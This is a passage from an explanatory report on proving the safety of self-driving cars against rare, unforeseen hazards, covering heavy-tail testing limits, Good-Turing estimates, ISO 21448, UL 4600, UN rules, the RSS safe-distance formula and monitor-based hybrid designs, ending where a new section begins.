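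If encounters with a hazard happen independently, at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of never meeting it in $T$ miles is $e^{-\lambda T}$. With $N$ hazards, the rate of dangerous encounters after the repairs is therefore, on average,

$$R(T) = N\lambda e^{-\lambda T}.$$

In world A, $\lambda T$ is 10 and each hazard has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of going unnoticed. In world B, $\lambda T$ is 0.01 and the chance is 99 per cent.

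| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of hazard | 100 | 100,000 |
| Distance between hazards before testing | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |
| Kinds still unseen after 10 million miles | almost certainly none | about 99,000 |
| Distance between hazards after repairs | about 220 million miles | about 10,100 miles |

The team in world B makes about 995 repairs, ten times as many as the team in world A, but its car is only 1 per cent safer. Halving the danger in world B takes 693 million miles of driving. A company with the 200 million autonomous miles that Waymo reports would have met only 18 per cent of the hazards. In Koopman's original version, a billion miles of testing raises the distance between unsafe surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

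Real roads presumably contain both common and rare hazards. Suppose that half the risk comes from 50 hazards like those in world A and half from 50,000 like those in world B. After 10 million miles of testing and a round of repairs, the distance between hazards doubles to about 20,000 miles. A second round of the same length increases it by only 1 per cent. Koopman calls this the heavy tail testing ceiling ("heavy tail" and "long tail" mean the same thing in his work). A company that judged its prospects from the first round would be far too optimistic.

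This arithmetic shows what a heavy tail would do, but it isn't evidence that real roads have one. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the real world. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), his summary of the argument, says only that a heavy tail "could" make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them.

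Another assumption in World B is that each repair removes exactly one hazard. Suppose instead that the 100,000 hazards fall into 1,000 groups of 100, and that a repair for one hazard works for its whole group. The car then meets a hazard from any given group once every 10 million miles on average. After 10 million miles, the developers have seen hazards from about 63 per cent of the groups, and their repairs have increased the average distance between hazards to about 27,000 miles. Koopman's summary also says that generalising from recorded driving to classes of unusual situation will help. How much it helps depends on how many hazards each repair removes, which nobody knows in advance.

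### The Good-Turing estimate

Developers could tell from their logs which world they were in. After 10 million miles, each log contains about 1,000 encounters with hazards. In world A, each hazard appears about ten times. In world B, about 990 hazards appear exactly once, which suggests that there are many more the cars have not yet encountered.

The statistician I. J. Good published a way to turn this clue into a number in 1953, and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German ciphers. Let $n$ be the number of events in the log and $N_1$ the number of kinds that appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is

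$$P(\text{next event is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}.$$

We can see why by checking, for each event in the log, whether the rest of the log contains another of the same kind. If it doesn't, the event would have surprised anyone who had seen only the rest. These surprises are exactly the events whose kind appears once, so their share is $N_1/n$. The next event on the road should be a surprise about as often.

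The same result follows from the formula for the two worlds. Suppose that kind $i$ occurs at a rate $\lambda_i$ per mile, where the rates can all differ. The chance of seeing it exactly once in $T$ miles is $\lambda_i T e^{-\lambda_i T}$, so the expected number of kinds seen once is

$$E[N_1] = \sum_i \lambda_i T e^{-\lambda_i T}.$$

The chance that kind $i$ is still unseen is $e^{-\lambda_i T}$, and if it is, it will turn up at the rate $\lambda_i$. The expected rate $U$ at which the car will now meet unseen kinds is therefore

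$$E[U] = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i T} = \frac{E[N_1]}{T}.$$

Dividing this by the overall rate of events, which is about $n/T$, gives $N_1/n$. Developers can calculate this ratio without knowing the individual rates, or even how many kinds exist. In world B the estimate is $990/1{,}000$, or 99 per cent, which matches the share of the danger that the developers had not yet seen.

Suppose a company's cars log 10,000 unusual events in a million miles, and 200 kinds of event appear only once. The chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind is $200/10{,}000$, or 2 per cent. Unusual events happen every 100 miles on average, so a new kind comes up about every 5,000 miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would encounter new kinds of event about 800 times in that week.

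That figure counts encounters with anything missing from the original log. Some kinds will turn up more than once in the week, so the fleet will discover fewer than 800 different kinds, and the rate will fall as the company adds them to the log. Chance variation is a minor problem. Another million miles on the same roads might easily give 186 or 214 kinds seen once, which would change the weekly figure by about 7 per cent.

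### What upsets the estimate

The choice of categories has a much larger effect. If engineers describe events in so much detail that no two are alike, every kind appears once and the estimate is 100 per cent. If they file everything under "unusual event", no kind appears once and the estimate is zero. Smaller choices matter too. Suppose 40 of the 200 kinds seen once are different animals on the road. Filing them all under "animal" leaves 160 kinds seen once, and the weekly figure drops from 800 to 640 although the road and the car are the same.

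A sensible rule is to put two events in the same category if the software that handles one also handles the other. Engineers often can't tell whether it does until they have tested the software on both. A reasonable-looking category such as "person holding a stop sign" would wrongly merge Koopman's construction worker with his pedestrian at the fixed pole. The right categories can also change when the company retrains its model, since different models misclassify different things.

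The derivation also assumes that the rates stay constant. The rate of encounters with e-scooters was zero until the first one went on sale, and nothing in earlier logs could have predicted the change. An estimate from one city may also be wrong for another. Even within one city, the fleet in the example would collect its million miles in less than two days, so its log would probably include no snow and no Halloween, which Koopman gives as an example of an event that changes how people behave on the street. A smaller fleet that drove the same distance over a year would give a better estimate.

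Events that come in bursts make the estimate too low. If ten cars meet the same flood on the same afternoon, the log records ten floods, and flooding no longer counts as a kind seen once. Suppose 50 kinds in the log each occurred in a single burst. Counting each burst as one event raises the number of kinds seen once from 200 to 250, and the estimate rises from one new kind every 5,000 miles to one every 4,000.

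Most of the 800 encounters would be harmless, since a car can drive past many strange things without special handling. Engineers can therefore limit the count to events that led to a near miss. If four of the 200 kinds seen once did so, engineers should expect about 16 near misses a week from kinds missing from the fleet's log. But chance could halve or double a count as small as four. The count may also leave out some near misses, because a car that misreads a scene may record nothing unusual. Finally, the estimate doesn't measure how severe the worst unseen event could be. For the million lottery tickets, the same method would correctly give a very low chance of finding a new kind of prize on the next ticket, but it wouldn't show that the prize could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

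### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

The car industry's standard for this problem, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm caused by cars in which nothing is broken. It defines safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". The insufficiency can be in the specification, for example if nobody told the car's designers that workers hold up stop signs by hand, or in the performance, for example if the designers specified hand-held signs but the software misses them at dusk.

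The current edition is the first, published in June 2022. It followed a preliminary version that ISO revised in 2019. ISO is preparing a second edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), which was a working draft on 3 July 2026.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. A scenario is hazardous if it causes a car to behave hazardously, so the same scenario can be hazardous for one car and not for another. If tests have shown that a car's software misses hand-held signs at dusk, that scenario is known and hazardous. The first e-scooter was an unknown scenario for every developer, but it was hazardous only for cars that would have mishandled it.

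*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the standard's process. Developers describe the car, its operational design domain and its driving policy, and set criteria for how much risk is acceptable. They then look for insufficiencies and for the triggering conditions, such as the dusk in the example, that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. If the estimated risk is too high, they change the design. Otherwise, they test the car on the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. They evaluate the residual risk before release, keep looking for problems while customers use the car, and take any they find back to the start of the process.

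Developers have to evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly. They can't do that for scenarios they have not identified, so the standard requires them to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that the number of scenarios in a category does not measure their risk. In the mixed world above, developers who identify and fix 50 common hazards halve the danger even though 50,000 hazards remain unknown, while in world B they identify and fix nearly 1,000 and barely reduce it.

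The same paper warns developers against treating scenarios and triggering conditions as independent. Suppose that 1 per cent of a car's miles are in roadworks and 1 per cent are in blinding low sun. If the two were independent, the car would encounter both at once in 1 mile in 10,000. But if the roadworks are on a road that runs east to west, and the car mostly uses it at rush hour, the car might face blinding low sun for a tenth of its miles in roadworks. The true figure would then be 1 mile in 1,000, ten times as high.

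Developers have considerable freedom in how they evaluate residual risk. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, reports that the standard suggests 16 methods but gives no figures for the number of hazardous scenarios or how often they occur. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) accepts that finding and fixing scenarios can in principle reduce the billions of miles of testing otherwise needed. But if the tail is heavy, with a great many hazardous scenarios that are each rare, finding enough of the unknown ones may cost more than any company can afford. All the evidence from known hazards could then suggest that a car is ready when it isn't.

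### Safety cases and UL 4600

UL 4600, a standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, requires developers to write a complete safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. The current edition, the third, dates from March 2023 and added self-driving lorries.

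A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as that a driverless taxi is acceptably safe in one city, and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. One narrower claim might be that unseen situations cause fewer than one injury per 10 million miles. A company could support it with a Good-Turing estimate and the share of past surprises that ended in injury. It would then have to defend its categories, show that its log covers a whole year, and, hardest of all, explain why the unseen situations should be no more harmful than those already in the log. Under ISO 21448, a developer also has to argue that the residual risk is low, but a safety case connects that argument to everything else the car's safety depends on, including hardware faults and the people who maintain the fleet.

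*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 21448 as insufficient for highly automated cars, even together with ISO 26262, the standard for hardware and software failures. It recommends UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083 to cover what those two standards leave out.

UL 4600 contains lists of things for developers to consider. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) states that these lists are not exhaustive and that design teams should add to them. It also describes its own requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, so a company can meet every requirement and still miss something. A safety case still gives a reviewer much more to question than a bare report of passed tests does, because the reviewer can see which assumption the claim of safety depends on and ask for better evidence.

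### What the UN rules require

Governments have now adopted a similar approach. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules voted for the first international regulation of fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions because two treaties govern international vehicle standards. Countries in the 1998 treaty, including the United States, are expected to start bringing some or all of the global technical regulation into national law. If they find they can't, they must explain why, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency. The parallel regulation under the 1958 treaty is still pending and will take effect on adoption.

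Both versions rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is reasonable for unforeseen events, because regulators cannot write tests for events they have not foreseen. Fixed tests would be easier to enforce, though, and manufacturers could not pass them by argument alone. A draft guide to the rules, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), divides driving into nominal, critical and failure situations, but it is meant to explain the requirements, not add to them.

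The duty to prevent foreseeable harm may not extend to unforeseen events, so the safety case has to cover them. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that the manufacturer must show that residual risk is below the threshold of "unreasonable risk". Residual risk includes the risk from situations the manufacturer has not identified, so a company can't meet this requirement just by listing the hazards it has fixed. Authorities can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests if the evidence does not convince them.

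The rules also require driverless systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Authorities can apply this standard to merging or stopping at a crossing, where they can watch what competent drivers do, but it is much less clear for a tsunami, which hardly any driver has encountered. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but calls them a beginning and warns against taking them as "definitive validation" of the technology.

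### Monitoring cars after deployment

A sceptic can object that no test puts a limit on dangers that nobody has imagined. Koopman makes this point about closed tracks and simulations, which test only what their designers have thought of. Repeating the tests doesn't help, because software that has been repaired until it passes them is free only of the bugs those tests can find. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) cite this problem as the "pesticide paradox", named after insects that survive a familiar poison. The software may still fail in a scene that differs very slightly from the tested one.

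The objection is weaker against testing on public roads, where cars can encounter situations nobody has imagined. The Good-Turing estimate uses those encounters to estimate how often unimagined situations occur. It can't estimate the frequency of events that only start happening after testing ends, or of disasters so rare that the test fleet was unlikely to encounter one.

Koopman and colleagues describe a possible reply, which is that a company can watch its cars closely after deployment, report unusual situations, and act on near misses before a similar situation causes a serious crash. Monitoring covers far more miles than testing and includes new objects as they appear on the road. It also lets a company limit the damage by taking its cars off the road if it sees too many dangerous surprises.

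How well this works again depends on how many hazards each repair covers. Suppose that the fleet driving 4 million miles a week operates in world B, that one encounter in 50 ends in a crash, and that engineers repair each hazard perfectly as soon as a car meets it. The fleet meets any particular hazard about once in five years, so after a year of repairs 81 per cent of the danger remains. First encounters with all the hazards would eventually cause about 2,000 crashes. If each repair instead covers a group of 100 hazards, the fleet meets more than 98 per cent of the groups within ten weeks, and first encounters with all 1,000 groups cause about 20 crashes.

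In practice, repairs take time, and Koopman warns that retraining a model on a problem does not always fix it. Passengers and other road users also bear the risk while the company learns. Koopman notes that the early aviation industry collected data and fixed faults as they appeared, but he thinks flying would never have become as safe as it is if the industry had kept waiting for crashes. In his view, the aim for cars is to catch enough edge cases for the public to accept the remaining risk. He expects that to take at least a decade, if it is possible at all.

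Monitoring is weakest when many cars meet the same surprise at once, a problem Koopman and colleagues raise against their own proposal. Usually, the first car to meet a new hazard gives the company time to protect the others. But in an earthquake, every car in the city, all running the same software, meets broken roads and dead traffic lights within the same minute. A larger fleet puts more cars on the road when an earthquake happens, but gives the company no more practice at handling one, because earthquakes don't become more frequent as the fleet grows.

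## Which general rules protect a car in events nobody predicted?

An earthquake can affect every car in a city at once, so each has to respond safely the first time. Marron and colleagues think machines can do this if some of their rules refer to general properties instead of named objects. A car can often detect whether something is in the road, how fast it is approaching and how far ahead the view is clear, even if its software has no name for the object.

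Marron and colleagues suggest classifying objects by property, an idea from database research, so that the software doesn't lose objects that fit no class, such as a tsunami wave. The software stores every object with whatever properties it can measure, and engineers separately define each class as a list of properties. The software might record the wave as a surface as wide as the road, 200 metres away and approaching at 10 metres per second. If engineers have defined a danger as anything that large and that fast, a rule to get away from danger covers the wave without a specific rule about water.

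Broad definitions also cover harmless things. Marron and colleagues illustrate the method with a class of dangerous species, which includes any living thing that has big eyes, has big teeth or can crawl. The class would include an unfamiliar snake, but also a baby. A car with similarly broad rules might brake hard for a cloud of steam.

### Design principles for the unexpected

Marron and colleagues drew up their design principles after talking with scientists and professionals, and added more after a student workshop. They give examples but report no trials on cars, although driverless taxis already use some of the principles.

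The best-established rule is to look ahead, since a car that sees further in space and time meets fewer surprises. Waymo's cars use sensors and prediction software to do this. Marron and colleagues suggest that a car also collect warnings during the trip, such as a snowstorm forecast. They wonder whether some of the drivers in Japan turned round because they heard a tsunami siren.

Companies have also built remote assistance, which lets cars ask for help. Marron and colleagues propose that cars also get help they haven't requested, because a car may not detect that it is in trouble. A passer-by should be able to warn the car of danger ahead, and a control centre should be able to stop it. Even a printed sticker would let a stranger report a stranded car that has lost its connection.

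Some limited alternative plans exist. Waymo's design lets a car take another route when something blocks the first. Marron and colleagues propose that a car that can't complete its trip should take the passenger to a railway station or call another taxi. They would give the car a general responsibility for the passenger's safety, as well as the goal of reaching an address.

Abstract reactions are rules such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Separate definitions specify what counts as not understanding and how each machine slows down. A car on a motorway might reduce its speed, while a delivery robot in a factory might stop at once. Waymo's design for a burning vehicle is similar, although Waymo has not shown how reliably it works. To follow such a rule, a car also needs a way to detect that it doesn't understand.

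World knowledge includes knowing that people can start moving by themselves but boxes can't, and how fast an electric scooter can get within seconds. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) cite a report of a driver-assistance system that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. They argue that people don't make this mistake because they know traffic lights are not in the sky. Waymo's vision-language model is an attempt to supply such knowledge from text and images, so this principle has been at least partly implemented.

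Probing means acting to find out more. Marron and colleagues imagine a factory vehicle that gently prods an unknown object to learn whether it is an empty cardboard box. A car could probe more mildly, by creeping forward to see round a parked lorry. Prodding remains a proposal for road cars, and it could injure someone if the object turned out to be a person under a blanket.

A self-monitoring machine checks its own state and history so that it does not keep repeating an action that fails. A car that has twice returned to the same closed street should stop trying to use it. The software on NASA's first DART spacecraft lacked such a check and kept resetting its position estimate. Checking for broken components is ordinary engineering, but Marron and colleagues propose software that also notices when its plans are failing.

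Another proposed rule is to copy what other drivers are doing at that moment, whereas learned planners copy human driving from recordings. If a car's lane is empty while the next lane holds a long queue, its lane is probably blocked ahead, and the car should join the queue. But the queue could also be for an exit the car doesn't need, so copying works best when combined with other evidence.

These principles are too loose for anyone to prove that a car follows them. For example, Marron and colleagues leave it to the designers to define what counts as slowing down.

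### A formula for safe distance

A safety envelope sets exact limits on speed and distance that the car keeps whatever its planner proposes. The best-known version is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, from the driving-technology company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, designed it partly because they thought testing could never be enough to demonstrate safety. They estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours and guessed that the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again.

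Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) has five rules, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present as common sense. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is limited, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, they calculate the shortest safe gap between a car and the one in front:

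$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{accel}}$. It then brakes at $b_{\text{rear}}$ or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than $b_{\text{front}}$. A negative result inside $[\ ]_+$ counts as zero.

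The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third gives its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then, and the last gives the front car's braking distance. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km per hour. The rear car reacts in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, and then brakes at 4 or more. The front car brakes at 8 at most. Then

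$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40 \text{ m}.$$

The rear car could therefore need about 65 m to stop while the front car needs only 25 m, and the gap has to cover the difference. At this speed, 40 m is a gap of two seconds. The result depends heavily on the chosen values:

| Change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 or more | 22 m |
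| Front car may brake at up to 10 | 45 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65 m |
| Rear car takes 1.5 seconds to react | 73 m |

The formula can protect a car in an event nobody predicted because it doesn't depend on why the front car brakes. The front car could be braking for a child, a sinkhole or a tsunami, and the gap would still be long enough if the front car's braking stays within the limit.

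### What the proof covers

If the gap is safe now, it has to shrink to $d_{\min}$ before the rear car can hit the front one. When it does, RSS allows the rear car to accelerate only within its limit during the reaction time, and then requires it to brake at $b_{\text{rear}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Since $d_{\min}$ is long enough for this response, no collision can happen during it. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small, so it covers the whole trip.

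RSS treats sideways distance in a similar way, and counts two cars as in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Otherwise a car could never drive beside another one. The car does the calculation separately for each neighbour and then obeys the strictest limit, so 20 neighbours require 20 calculations instead of one for every combination of things they might do. To make this work, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had to avoid rules that could conflict. For example, if RSS required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, the car might also have to brake at the same time.

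*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to prove that the rules for lengthwise distance prevent collisions. It also translates the verified model into code in a way that preserves the proof, and compares the model with simulated driving. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), objects that Mobileye stated the equations of motion precisely but did not put the rules into formal logic, so nobody could derive all their consequences. It rewrites the rules as obligations and permissions. A car must not drive aggressively but may drive assertively, and where assertive driving becomes aggressive depends on the society.

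Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if every road user follows RSS. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to braking systems for human drivers, and its guarantee also depends on everyone complying. A single car following RSS among ordinary drivers is guaranteed only not to cause a collision. For example, a car in the middle lane with vehicles on all sides can't escape if one of them swerves into it. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) also states that no car can guarantee absolute safety through its own behaviour. It cites a related method that calculates every area other road users could reach, excluding behaviour for which they alone would be responsible.

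### Speed when the view is blocked

RSS also requires a car to assume that any hidden place might contain a road user moving at any reasonable speed. For example, a bend might limit the view to 20 m, with something stationary just beyond that distance. Setting $v_f$ to zero in the formula, and keeping the other values from the earlier example, gives a top speed of 9.9 metres per second, or about 36 km per hour. At 72 km per hour, the car would need a clear view of 65 m. The same calculation applies if fog shortens the range of the sensors, provided the car can determine the reduced range.

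The word "reasonable" is necessary because a car at a junction with a blocked view could otherwise never move. However slowly it edged out, a hidden vehicle could in theory be approaching fast enough to hit it. RSS therefore lets the car assume a maximum speed for hidden traffic, which can be higher on a road that has priority. The car then approaches slowly enough to be safe from any vehicle travelling within that limit.

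This assumption is more troubling for people on foot. RSS allows a car passing a parked vehicle to assume that a pedestrian hidden behind it will not suddenly run out. Without an assumption like this, cars would have to crawl past every parked van, but children do run out. A more cautious assumption would protect more of them but slow traffic, and mathematics can't determine how cautious it should be.

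### What a car may assume about others

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out which assumptions about other road users a safety model must include. For common driving situations, these cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour, such as how hard the car ahead may brake, how fast a hidden road user may be moving and how long others may take to react. The standard does not set values for these assumptions, so two companies can follow it and still keep very different distances from other road users.

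Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set the values, because these values determine the balance between safety and traffic flow. They also accept different values for wet or icy roads, and for machines that react faster than people. With a common list of assumptions, a regulator can at least ask each company which values it chose and why, but the list can't ensure that other drivers stay within those assumptions.

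### Where the guarantee ends

The formula needs correct measurements. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list four kinds of sensing error: missing an object, detecting one that isn't there, measuring its position or speed wrongly, and misreading its meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light. If the software misses an object, the car never calculates a safe distance to it. Small errors can also matter. In one example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second approaches a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. The car must start braking at 3 metres per second squared if the vehicle is in its lane, but can carry on if the vehicle is on the roadside. An error of 5 metres, only 3 per cent of the distance, can make the software confuse the two positions.

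Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent sensing systems should be able to detect every object. If each misses one object in 10,000 and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same object once in 100 million. This independence is doubtful for unanticipated objects, because an object unfamiliar to one system may be unfamiliar to the other. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the RSS model, cites later work on uncertain perception, a software library that implements the model, and studies that fit its parameters to recorded human driving.

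The safety envelope reduces a car's need to recognise objects but doesn't remove it, because the formula also needs values that suit the object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a pedestrian accelerates at no more than 2 metres per second squared, and they would not use the same figure for a motorcycle. Before the first e-scooters appeared, nobody had chosen a value for them. A car could use cautious values for anything it can't identify, but it would slow down for many harmless things.

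Other drivers may also do things the model excludes. In the example with a 40 m gap, if the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, and the rear car brakes at only 4, the lowest rate the rules allow, the rear car hits the front car at about 6 metres per second. The rear car may also brake more slowly than the model assumes. If it is on unexpected ice and can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of about 96 m. It would increase its distance if it could detect the ice, but might not if it had never encountered ice before.

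Suppose the car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stopped lorry. The following car has just over 40 m in which to stop. It could stop in 38 m by braking at 8 metres per second squared, but at the minimum braking rate it may need 65 m. RSS does not require a car to keep enough distance for this case, because it lets the car rely on the driver ahead to keep a safe distance from the lorry. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that there may be no one clearly responsible for such a crash.

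RSS might respond wrongly to a tsunami. Its basic rule for two vehicles heading towards each other is that both brake to a stop. The wave won't brake, so a car that only stopped would obey the rule and still be swept away. The fifth rule requires an evasive manoeuvre if one is available, but the software would first have to treat the wave as something to avoid, and the planner would then have to find the manoeuvre.

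Caution can also make a car drop back repeatedly in traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that motorway drivers often follow more closely than their stopping distance. If a car leaves a 40 m gap and another driver moves into the middle of it, the car has to drop back, and someone else may then take the new gap. They wanted to avoid timid driving, so RSS lets a car merge if the driver behind has enough time to respond, even though that driver has to slow down. It still doesn't allow the car to force its way into a queue with no room, as some human drivers do.

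Correct rules can also stop traffic altogether. Sifakis and Harel describe four vehicles that reach a four-way stop at the same time and strictly obey the right of way, so they all stay safe but wait for one another indefinitely. People usually solve this by waving another driver through, and Marron and colleagues include negotiation among the abilities they want machines to have.

### The case for a new engineering foundation

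Harel and colleagues think isolated rules and richer tests are not enough. They call for "autonomics", a publicly available set of methods and tools for building autonomous machines. Their example is a robot that parks cars, which is much simpler than a driverless car. A customer could reasonably ask whether the robot would notice a child left on the back seat or a dog under the car, and what it would do if someone ran after it shouting.

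Harel and colleagues see three main gaps. One is that engineers can't yet specify the right behaviour when goals conflict. If a delivery is very urgent, a factory owner might want the vehicle to drive carefully past a stop sign without stopping, while the manufacturer might insist that it always stop, to limit liability. Harel and colleagues doubt that anyone can prescribe the right choice in advance for every such case.

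Engineers also need better ways to analyse what a machine does. Suppose a test vehicle drives correctly between two posts that are barely far enough apart. It may have misidentified one and succeeded by luck, so testers have to check what its software detected as well as where it went. Explaining a decision afterwards is also difficult. *Creating a Foundation for Next-Generation Autonomous Systems* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2021) points out that a full event log may be too detailed for a court, while a summary written by a person may contain errors or bias.

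It is still unclear how to combine hand-written rules with machine learning. Harel and colleagues would use machine learning to read traffic signs and a written rule to keep the car below a known speed limit. A rule might also keep the car in its lane on a clean, well-marked road, with a learned component taking over when sand covers the surface. The system would then have to detect whether the road is clean or sandy, which may be as hard as the driving itself.

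Harel and colleagues report three replies to their position. Some people think the benefits of autonomous machines justify the risks, others think rigorous methods can't cope with problems this complex, and others think the existing tools are good enough and only need time. The last group's argument has since become stronger, because Waymo has put driverless taxis on the road without waiting for a new foundation, although its mileage is little help in judging how cars handle the very rare events that worry Harel and colleagues. But their paper proposes a research programme without any experiments, so it gives no evidence that cars built on the new foundation would do better.

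### Combining models with learning

Sifakis and Harel propose a more specific design, a hybrid in which a simple, trusted part supervises a complex, untrusted one. They think traditional engineering can't handle the complexity of traffic, and that a car controlled entirely by learned software can't offer sufficient guarantees. They cite a study that found 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles, and doubt that engineers can design a separate safeguard for each one.

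An untrusted system, such as a neural network, could drive the car while a trusted monitor checks its output against essential properties like a safe distance from other vehicles. If the output would violate one of these properties, the monitor switches control to a trusted backup that provides only a minimal service, for example slowing down in the lane. The monitor returns control to the untrusted system once it recovers. An older arrangement, called Simplex, puts the machine in a safe state and shuts it down.

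The monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent harm, and RSS can define when it must act. In the 40 m example, a monitor that waits until the gap has fallen to 30 m may be too late. The validation layer in Waymo's design resembles this arrangement, so the idea is already in use on the road in some form. However, Waymo's description does not establish that its checks meet the standard of proof that Sifakis and Harel want.

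Sifakis and Harel acknowledge that nobody can verify the learned parts the way they can verify the rest. They suggest "relative verification", which means proving that the other parts are correct, assuming the learned parts are. The monitor's data about the road normally comes from neural networks, so if they miss a pedestrian, the monitor may allow a path that hits that person. An independent sensor, like the one NASA's investigators recommended after the DART accident, would reduce this risk.

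Another objection is that engineers have to choose the essential properties in advance. A monitor that checks distance, speed and traffic law will not stop a car from driving onto a weakened bridge if nobody included the strength of the road surface. General properties cover far more situations than named objects do, but engineers can still overlook a property. The trusted backup has a similar weakness, because stopping in the lane is a poor response on a railway crossing.

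Sifakis and Harel do not claim that their design would solve these problems. They think it is infeasible to formally verify a whole autonomous traffic system, and that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to assess one. They also doubt that such systems will reach the confidence level expected of aircraft, about one failure in a billion hours, and suggest that society should probably settle for machines that share the work with people. Companies that have removed the driver rely instead on learned software for much of what the written rules leave out.

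## Do learned driving models cope with situations missing from their training?

Most learned driving software is first trained to imitate human drivers. An end-to-end model turns sensor data into a driving path without hand-written stages in between, and engineers usually train it until its paths resemble recordings of good driving. Nobody writes a rule for a fallen tree, so the car's response to one depends on whether the model has learned something general enough to apply.

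### Learning by imitation

Each training example pairs a sensor reading $x_i$ with the path an expert driver then took. The path is a list of $H$ waypoints $w_{i,h}$, the positions the car reached at regular intervals. From the same reading, a model with internal numbers $\theta$ produces its own waypoints $\hat{w}_h$. Training searches for the numbers that give

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left\lVert \hat{w}_h(x_i;\theta) - w_{i,h}\right\rVert,$$

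the smallest average distance between the model's paths and the expert's over all $N$ examples. Ordinary driving dominates this average. If one example in 3,000 shows an animal on the road, a model can get that example badly wrong and still score well.

The recordings also contain few mistakes, because good drivers seldom make them. Suppose a model steers slightly too far to the right, and after a second the car is 20 cm closer to the kerb than the expert would have been. The cameras now show a view that is rare in the training data. The model's next path is therefore likely to be a little worse, taking the car to a position that is even rarer in the data.

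A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let $\varepsilon$ be a very small chance of a mistake at each step, and suppose that after a mistake the car stays off course for the rest of a drive of $T$ steps. A mistake at step $t$ then costs $T-t$ steps, and the expected number of steps off course is about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(T-t)\approx \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon T^2.$$

If the car recovered after one step, the figure would be $\varepsilon T$. With ten decisions a second, a one-minute drive has 600 steps, so a car that can't recover spends 300 times as long off course as one that recovers after a single step. Real models do correct many small errors, and engineers can add examples of recoveries to the training data. But *AutoAgent0* (2026), a study from UCLA and three other American universities, describes how errors can still lead a car into a state that was rare in its model's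 training data, where the model keeps proposing unsafe paths or makes no progress.

Many tests can't detect this problem because they are open-loop. Researchers compare the path a model outputs for a recorded scene with what the human driver did, but no car follows the model's path. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what happens next, so errors can build up as they would on a road.

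### A hand-written detour sign

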